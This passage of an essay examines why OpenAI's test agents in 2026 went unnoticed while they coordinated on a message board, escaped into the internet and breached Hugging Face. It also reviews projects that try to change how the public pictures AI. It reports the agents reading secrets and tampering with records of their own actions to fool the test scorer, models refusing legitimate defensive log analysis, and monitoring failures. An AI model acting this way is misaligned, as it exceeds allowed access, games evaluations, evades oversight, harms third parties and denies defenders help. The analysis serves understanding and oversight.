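The obstacles Hugging Face faced were unrelated to what its staff imagined. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Its first attempts to analyse the log also failed. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In late July, Platformer reported,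 frustration over these refusals led Nvidia and more than 40 other companies and organisations to form an alliance to share security tools.

Other institutions quickly accepted Hugging Face's explanation. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, has the same date, although a program wrote it. A Thai government cybersecurity notice, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), followed on 21 July. All three were based on Hugging Face's account, so they don't show that anyone else would have spotted the agents. But they count against the idea that officials dismiss such reports as science fiction.

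Hugging Face was also an unusually well-prepared victim. Its staff work with AI models every day and could run a large one on their own machines. One reader who commented on the disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation could analyse such an attack. A hospital or a town council might have fixed the vulnerability and blamed an ordinary hacker, without ever learning that an AI agent was responsible.

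### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. They found that the agents were using a shared file service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

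These responders correctly identified the source on the day of the alert, rather than mistaking the agents for a human intruder or a software bug, but they underestimated the agents. Of the three forms of misrecognition, this is closest to noticing a threat and dismissing it, though OpenAI does not explain why the staff thought the run could continue.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded the file service and took it down. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the service's developer about a flaw the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

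According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point, or did not realize it was important. An internal team had seen it in May and responders in June. Several people therefore understood at least part of what was happening, but that understanding didn't reach the people who could have kept the tests closed.

### Accounts of who contacted whom

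Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI writes that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. The disclosure described an autonomous agent that appeared to run on security research software. OpenAI had been running agents of that kind and had cleaned up after them less than two weeks earlier. Nothing in its report suggests that anyone there asked on 17 July whether the agent might be theirs.

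At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, another alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its internal systems. Agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats this attack as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

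Responders then searched files that the agents had stored on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to get these replaced, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the break-in while investigating a different problem, and it needed Hugging Face's records to confirm it.

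Other accounts differ from this one:

- The statement that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July credits its security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". It adds that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two teams connected. It doesn't mention the enquiry of 17 July.
- Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference. He puts the first contact on 16 July and the realisation on 20 July.
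- According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. Its sources were Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people familiar with the investigation.
- The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, which also relies on Reuters, has OpenAI staff confirming the link from internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

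The accounts from OpenAI and Wolf are compatible if Wolf did not count a customer's enquiry as communication about the hack. The reported weekend timing is harder to reconcile, because OpenAI maintains that nothing on 19 July pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Its report is the more detailed source, though its staff had an obvious interest in the timing. Evidence from Hugging Face's side also supports the later date, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face learned only in the week of 20 July that OpenAI was responsible.

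The July statement's claim that OpenAI found the activity itself is accurate only for the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Whichever of these accounts is correct, nobody at OpenAI connected the break-in with the company's own tests until at least five days after it ended.

### Explanations for the delay

OpenAI had detailed records of the events, but nobody read them in time. It later reconstructed what happened to the minute and gave about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, to METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that reviewed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on the coding agents its employees used, and paid less attention to research runs. Four people told Reuters, according to The News International, that the company tests several models at once and sometimes produces more data than its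 monitoring can handle.

The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood described a large project by the agents to tamper with the records of their own actions. Kokotajlo later warned senators of this danger, but in this case the agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive people, and maintains that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors see.

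OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the run continued after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

Unclear responsibility explains more. OpenAI concedes that agents' actions do not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents. A security responder who finds agents passing notes may regard it as a matter for researchers, while a researcher may assume that security is handling it. Consistent with this, the company plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause or end a test. Under its new rules, staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless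 they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff seem to have let the run continue because nothing had shown that it had to stop.

The habit of assuming a human intruder probably played a smaller part inside OpenAI. In its report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, but it does not admit that its own staff assumed this. They knew in June and early July that the activity came from agents. The enquiry of 17 July is the most likely exception, because by asking whether an attack had affected its data, OpenAI was treating itself as a possible victim. If staff had a fixed idea of the attacker that day, it was probably the outsider whom security staff deal with every week, just as the NSA had pictured foreign spies in 1984.

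ExploitGym also made hacking look normal. An alert from the payroll department about hostile activity would be alarming, but ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so some hostile activity is intended. Sih and colleagues' point about general cues applies here, since the smell of an injured neighbour gives little warning where some animal is always injured. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, but it fits the decision of 27 June better than a lack of information does.

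OpenAI's managers may have underestimated their models. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that models are now capable in so many ways that people can lose track of how good they are at any one of them. This would be a failure of expectation, so this explanation comes closer than the others to the claim about institutions. But films would have led managers to expect more capable models, and someone who took *Neuromancer* or *Terminator* seriously would have been more likely to stop the run in June.

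No published investigation cites expectations drawn from fiction as a cause. OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosure don't mention fiction. METR and Redwood could hardly have settled the question, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, and most of the missed warnings and all of the late discovery fell outside those dates.

This silence is only moderate evidence, since no one seems to have asked the staff what they pictured. They might have thought of a film on 27 June and dismissed the possibility of an escape for that reason. Messages from that day could show whether anyone raised it and how colleagues replied. Those records may yet come out, as Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

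### Other incidents

In the weeks after the Hugging Face case became public, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. They involved three organisations and went back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The timing suggests that one known example prompts people to look for more, much as the bettongs became warier after living with cats.

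On 18 June, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. An incident in a May test of Google's Gemini became public only in September. Such delays include both the time people took to notice and the time they took to tell anyone. Slow discovery might reflect a failure to imagine an AI intruder, but slow notification has more ordinary causes, such as legal caution or embarrassment. The dates alone don't show how much of each delay was due to slow discovery.

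A good defence against an AI agent may need little imagination. In July, during runs by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, the maintainer of an open-source project (the person who decides which changes to accept) rejected code from an agent. Maintainers routinely review contributions from strangers, and they can turn down bad code without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it.

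By the end of the year, reporters treated such incidents as established fact. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) lists unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models among the reasons for new laws. It does not give a detection date for any autumn case, so the July break-in remains the best case for examining who noticed what.

### "Skynet Day"

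On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and that nobody had intended the attack. Reuters reported that this second announcement drew global attention. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WTOP, that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July.

That sequence helps to show what people were reacting to. They could have read about a bodiless AI attacker five days earlier. The news on 21 July was that the AI had escaped its makers' control, as happens in the *Terminator* films. If people were reacting to the escape, the label shows that they recognized the right thing. But OpenAI is much more famous than Hugging Face, and that alone could explain much of the extra attention.

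Specialists also reacted to the loss of control. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". The Associated Press described a told-you-so moment for researchers who had warned of such things for years. Midway through the article, it also said plainly that the Skynet of the films was not at hand, which corrected the headline idea for readers who got that far.

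The Skynet label is misleading about motive, because Skynet attacks people to protect itself, while OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in a test. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Neither account involves hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, pointed out that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

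Calling the incident Skynet also suggests a single mind. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. Fiction has almost no examples of many agents attacking together, and the name hides what was newest about the incident.

The date may be the most misleading part of the "Judgment Day" label. In the films, Judgment Day is when the machine wakes up and attacks, but 22 July 2026 is when the public found out. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for nine days, and agents had been getting onto the internet without permission since May. People who expect a dangerous AI to reveal itself on a particular day will pay less attention to eight weeks of odd log entries, a message board and an unexplained outage.

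At least one film reference was more precise. Under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader called the attack the plot of *Terminator 2*, and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*. The correction fits, because in the third film officers mistake Skynet for an ordinary virus.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) asked how the incident differed from a real precedent, the Morris worm. The worm, which a graduate student released in 1988, was also an experiment that escaped the lab, and it disabled much of the early internet. Schneier also asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 law against hacking. The worm is a more useful comparison than Skynet for deciding who is responsible, because it directs attention to the people who ran the experiment, but it is less useful for understanding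 the agents' behaviour, because it followed fixed instructions and could not find a new route when one failed.

The film picture of AI could still do damage by influencing the choice of defence. The Associated Press reported in December that some lawmakers want certain AI companies to keep a "kill switch" for use in a breach. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to shut down six workspaces that the agents had created, disable 311 file stores used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts. They reported shutting down all runs of the model family by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. A law that assumes one machine with one switch would not be the best defence against this kind of incident. OpenAI is building a tool to find and stop every run of a given type across the company, which is closer to what the July incident required.

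## Attempts to change the stories and images

If films have taught people to expect the wrong kind of machine, other stories and pictures might correct that expectation. Campaigners, academics, forecasters and a defence ministry have all tried this. Hardly any checked whether their work changed what their audience expected, and some of the replacements leave out software agents entirely, as the action scenes in the *Terminator* films do.

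### What experts thought was missing

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics from computing, literature, media, social science and other fields in the summer of 2020 about which stories dominate discussion of AI and which are missing. The interviewees thought that films, journalists and technology companies pushed the subject to extremes, in which AI either solves every problem or destroys everyone. The film they mentioned most was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

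They mostly wanted stories about daily life. More than half asked for more about AI in music and art. Others suggested stories about AI sorting post, watering lawns, designing meat substitutes, easing patients' loneliness and exposing bias in policing. One expected that many stories about AI would be "boring stories". Chubb and colleagues think such stories go untold because they attract less attention and less advertising.

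None of the themes the group suggested resembles a program that breaks into computers to reach a goal. Almost all the academics treated superintelligence as a matter for fiction, and one scientist called the idea that AI systems could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense". That was a fair description of the systems of 2020, but a writer who followed the group's advice would have done little to prepare anyone for the summer of 2026. The experts also relied on templates, which they drew from the AI they were working with at the time.

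One interviewee suggested replacing the word "AI" in a story with "software" to see whether the story still makes sense, a test that has held up better. Another applied much the same test to HAL, arguing that it put the mission ahead of the crew because somebody had specified its goal badly.

The table lists five attempts to supply a different picture.

| Project | Main audience | What it offers in place of the robot | Evidence of an effect |
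|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* (2017) | Diplomats and the public | Small armed drones | Over 70 million views, by its sponsor's count; no measure of opinion |
| The French Red Team (2019 to 2023) | Defence planners | Several unfamiliar kinds of war | None published |
| Better Images of AI (from 2021) | Journalists and others who choose pictures | Software, and the people who make and use it | Some use by the press; nothing on readers |
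| Worldbuilding and script contests (from 2022) | Writers, and through them viewers | Societies that AI has made fairer or greener | None reported |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Policymakers and the AI industry | Huge numbers of copies of one program | The US vice-president said he had read it |

### Pictures without robots

Jennifer Chubb, who led the interviews, later advised Better Images of AI. She and a fellow adviser argued in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (Chubb and Çetin, 2022) that images of humanoid robots and glowing brains impede public understanding and hide the people responsible for AI. The project had opened a free picture library in December 2021. According to infoDOCKET's *New Resource* (2021), the early pictures illustrated technologies such as computer vision, as well as the "click workers" who label data for machine learning.

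Dihal and Duarte (2023) based their guide, *Better Images of AI*, on a year of roundtables and workshops with more than 100 experts. They advise against eight clichés, including the colour blue, descending code and references to science fiction. They say a picture should show what the system can do "and nothing more", include the people who work with it, and suit the kind of AI in the story.

That last rule would help editors illustrate stories about software agents, for example by using a server log instead of a red-eyed skull for the Hugging Face break-in. The other advice fits such stories less well. A journalism professor at one roundtable wanted pictures to show that "the human is always in the loop", and Dihal and Duarte object to human-like images partly because they suggest that AI acts independently. But no person was directing OpenAI's agents during their weekend inside Hugging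 Face's systems. An editor in 2023 who showed only what AI could already do would have avoided hype, but would have had no reason to show readers anything like that weekend. The project's preference for pictures with people in them does have one advantage, which is that they prompt readers to ask who was running the test.

The library has had some success. Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in an interview for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that the *Guardian* sometimes seemed to use its pictures. But when she took on a healthcare client, none of the pictures suited the work. She said that the people who write about AI rarely choose the illustrations. Image generators also learned from the old clichés. When the interviewer asked ChatGPT to picture recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens.

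DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its own collection, *Visualising AI*, in which artists illustrate subjects such as video compression. As a company that builds AI, Google has an obvious interest in making it look attractive. AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) announced further advice.

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers who see the new pictures understand AI better. Dihal and Duarte write that stock images strongly influence non-experts, but in the American experiment with smart speakers and film villains, pictures alone did not significantly change support for AI. Pictures may still affect what people think AI is, which that experiment did not measure.

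### A film about small drones

*Slaughterbots* is a seven-minute film about weapons that choose their own targets. A chief executive presents a tiny drone on stage, and then what looks like news footage shows swarms of the drones killing people. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film, and the film's director, Stewart Sugg, describes it as an attempt to build support for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder, 2017) that the production company came up with the sales presentation.

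The Institute and Russell showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, while government experts were meeting there for UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted the screening (Common Dreams, 2017). The Future of Life Institute (2017) hoped that the negotiations would lead to a historic treaty. Four years later it released a sequel before another UN conference and was still asking governments to act, in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021). The Institute reported 70 million views for the first film, but that figure doesn't measure whether it persuaded anyone.

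The drones in *Slaughterbots* have no faces and no malice, and people send them to kill. The film therefore corrects the image of robots as humanlike and malicious, but it still presents the threat as a physical machine. Someone who has seen it is better prepared for a real kind of weapon, but not for an intruder on a network.

Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons specialist, objected in IEEE Spectrum (2017) that the film *Slaughterbots* was "very much science fiction" and that its polish hid leaps of logic. In its plot, militaries build the drones and terrorists quickly get hold of them. After the film's defenders replied, Scharre wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2018) that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions react to technology. Viewers who find the technology in a cautionary film plausible may also accept, without noticing, the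 assumption that governments would fail to control it.

### Hopeful worlds

The Institute has also tried to reach television writers. At an event covered in Hollywood, Health & Society's *Slaughterbots to Utopias*, Institute representative Emilia Javorsky joined a panel with writers and producers. One of them, Keith Eisner, had already won an award for "Killer Robots", an episode of the political drama *Madam Secretary*.

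It runs contests for the opposite kind of story. Scientific American reported that teams in the Worldbuilding Competition design futures with friendly AI. In one, a central AI shares out goods fairly, and in another, artificial governments argue for peace. The Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, run with Hollywood, Health & Society and others, gives awards for television scripts. The first winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and a rare murder unsettles the residents. Javorsky argues that people cannot steer towards a good future unless they can imagine one.

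This addresses a gap, since the Budapest students could describe a ruined world in detail but had little to say about a good one. It helps less with recognising threats. In Christiano's scenario of a slow loss of control, people also grow richer while machines run more and more of their institutions. A viewer who has learned to see an AI that distributes goods as fair may be slower to ask who could overrule it.

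### Scenarios written for officials

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, comes closer than the other projects to depicting software agents. It follows a fictional American company that runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI as a research workforce. The copies improve their successors faster than the staff can check them, and one version deceives its makers. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on and humanity dies, and in the other, the company slows down. Robots appear late in the story, in factories that the AIs plan.

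JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race with China drives the plot. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. But Vance had warned about authoritarian rivals and AI in a speech in Paris that February, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, so the interview can't show that the scenario changed his mind.

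*AI 2027* matched the events of July 2026 in the large number of AI copies and in staff losing track of what the copies were doing. It was less useful on motive and scale. Its deceptive AI aims to shape its successor, while OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in a test. A manager who had read *AI 2027* might have taken the message board more seriously in June, or might have decided that the board was too petty to be the start of such a scenario.

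The French defence ministry used fiction more systematically. From 2019 its innovation agency recruited about ten science fiction writers and artists, known as the Red Team, to imagine conflicts between 2030 and 2060. Officers and scientists worked through the ideas with them. In one published scenario, a nation of pirates attacks a space elevator in French Guiana. In another, people live inside separate virtual versions of reality and can't agree on what is happening when their city is attacked.

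The writers' method suits the problem, though they weren't trying to correct the public's idea of AI. They produced several scenarios instead of one, for readers who could act on them, and had specialists who could question the details. Reagan similarly had General Vessey to consult after watching *WarGames*. But the ministry kept some scenarios secret and has published no evidence that any scenario changed a plan or a purchase.

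### The As-If Machine

The most careful test of a new kind of story concerned science funding and satellite security, not AI danger. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would care more about a remote policy risk after writing about it happening to them.

Participants first fill in a form about their lives. One AI component uses the answers to write an opening scene, another predicts how the event would affect that person, and a third turns both into a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, a fourth component suggests the next few words. The researchers told this component not to describe what the writer felt, because early users had objected to a machine inventing their emotions. Across both experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, about one in six.

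The science funding experiment randomly split 1,007 American adults, recruited online, into three groups. One group co-wrote a story in which they had to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. Another read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The third used the same writing tool on an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The satellite experiment used the same design with 894 participants. Co-writers imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day, and readers got a scenario from a NATO workshop.

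Afterwards, everyone rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and answered questions about policy. The table shows how much higher the co-writers scored, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Compared with | Closeness | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Writing about something else | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
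| Satellite security | Reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Writing about something else | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen co-writer will feel closer to the issue than a randomly chosen person from a comparison group about 60 times in 100. For a difference of 0.90, it is about 74 times in 100. With no effect, it would be 50.

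Writing about an event made it feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but it changed people's policy views much more in the one about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions on science funding were already settled. Over two years, the news media had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellites, and people's politics explained more of their answers about it. Participants who knew little about science funding did change their views. The researchers did not vary how settled opinions were, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

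If this is right, general warnings about AI may now resemble science funding as a topic, because most Americans have heard many of them and hold an opinion. The behaviour of software agents may be more like satellite security. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the comments on what had worked described discovering a hidden dependence on satellites, often for card payments. The surveys on shopping sites and streaming services found that people overlook background AI in much the same way.

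The method had a drawback that matters for policy. When participants said what had not worked, 12.8% of the substantive complaints about the science story were that their own predicament had drawn attention away from funding as a public question. One person had become "more focused on science funding in my own life". Among complaints about the satellite story, 16.7% were that it showed the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. These are shares of the complaints, not of participants, and the experiments did not measure whether thinking about a personal predicament reduced attention to policy. Still, a person who had imagined an AI agent emptying their bank account might likewise think about passwords instead of whether companies should test such agents on connected machines.

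Some participants also rejected the stories as far-fetched. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite scenario, which one person found "a bit too doomsday to be believable". This complaint is close to dismissing the scenario as science fiction. That scenario still had the larger effect on policy views, so some participants' doubts did not cancel its effect on the others.

Participants answered the questions right after writing, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts a week. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the tool as a whole, so they can't say how much the personal details contributed.

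### New templates and false stories

The main objection to these projects is that a vivid new story can become a narrow template too. Yudkowsky's point about invented details applies to *AI 2027* as much as to *The Matrix*. Readers of *AI 2027* may watch the leading American company and its Chinese rival, and pay less attention to a smaller firm whose agents have escaped from a routine test. Dihal and Duarte's picture of AI as a tool in human hands is narrow in a different way.

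How much harm this does depends on whether a new picture pushes out the others. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the public can keep several in mind at once, but a planning department with one budget can plan for fewer. The best protection is probably to give planners several contradictory scenarios, as the Red Team did, and to include dull ones.

Stories can convey false pictures just as well as true ones, and this objection is harder to answer. American interrogators took from *24* the false idea that torture gets results. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that somebody could use their tool to make an invented risk feel personal to a chosen audience. They think the tool is less dangerous than material people only read, because participants write the story and can refuse suggestions. But whoever sets up the tool chooses the scenario and could hide its purpose.

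Readers' scepticism is a weak safeguard. Participants reasonably judged the 14-month wait by their experience of doctors, but people have no such experience of an unfamiliar threat. Someone who knows the facts therefore has to check the story before it reaches its audience.

Researchers could measure the problem with the As-If Machine, since its code is public and they can change the scenario by editing a plain text file. One group could co-write a story based on the records of the July break-in while another co-writes one about a vengeful robot. Both groups could then try to pick out the incidents caused by agents from a mixed set of reports. With about 300 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. If both stories raised concern equally but only the accurate one improved people's judgements, concern would be a poor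 measure of whether a story had prepared people.
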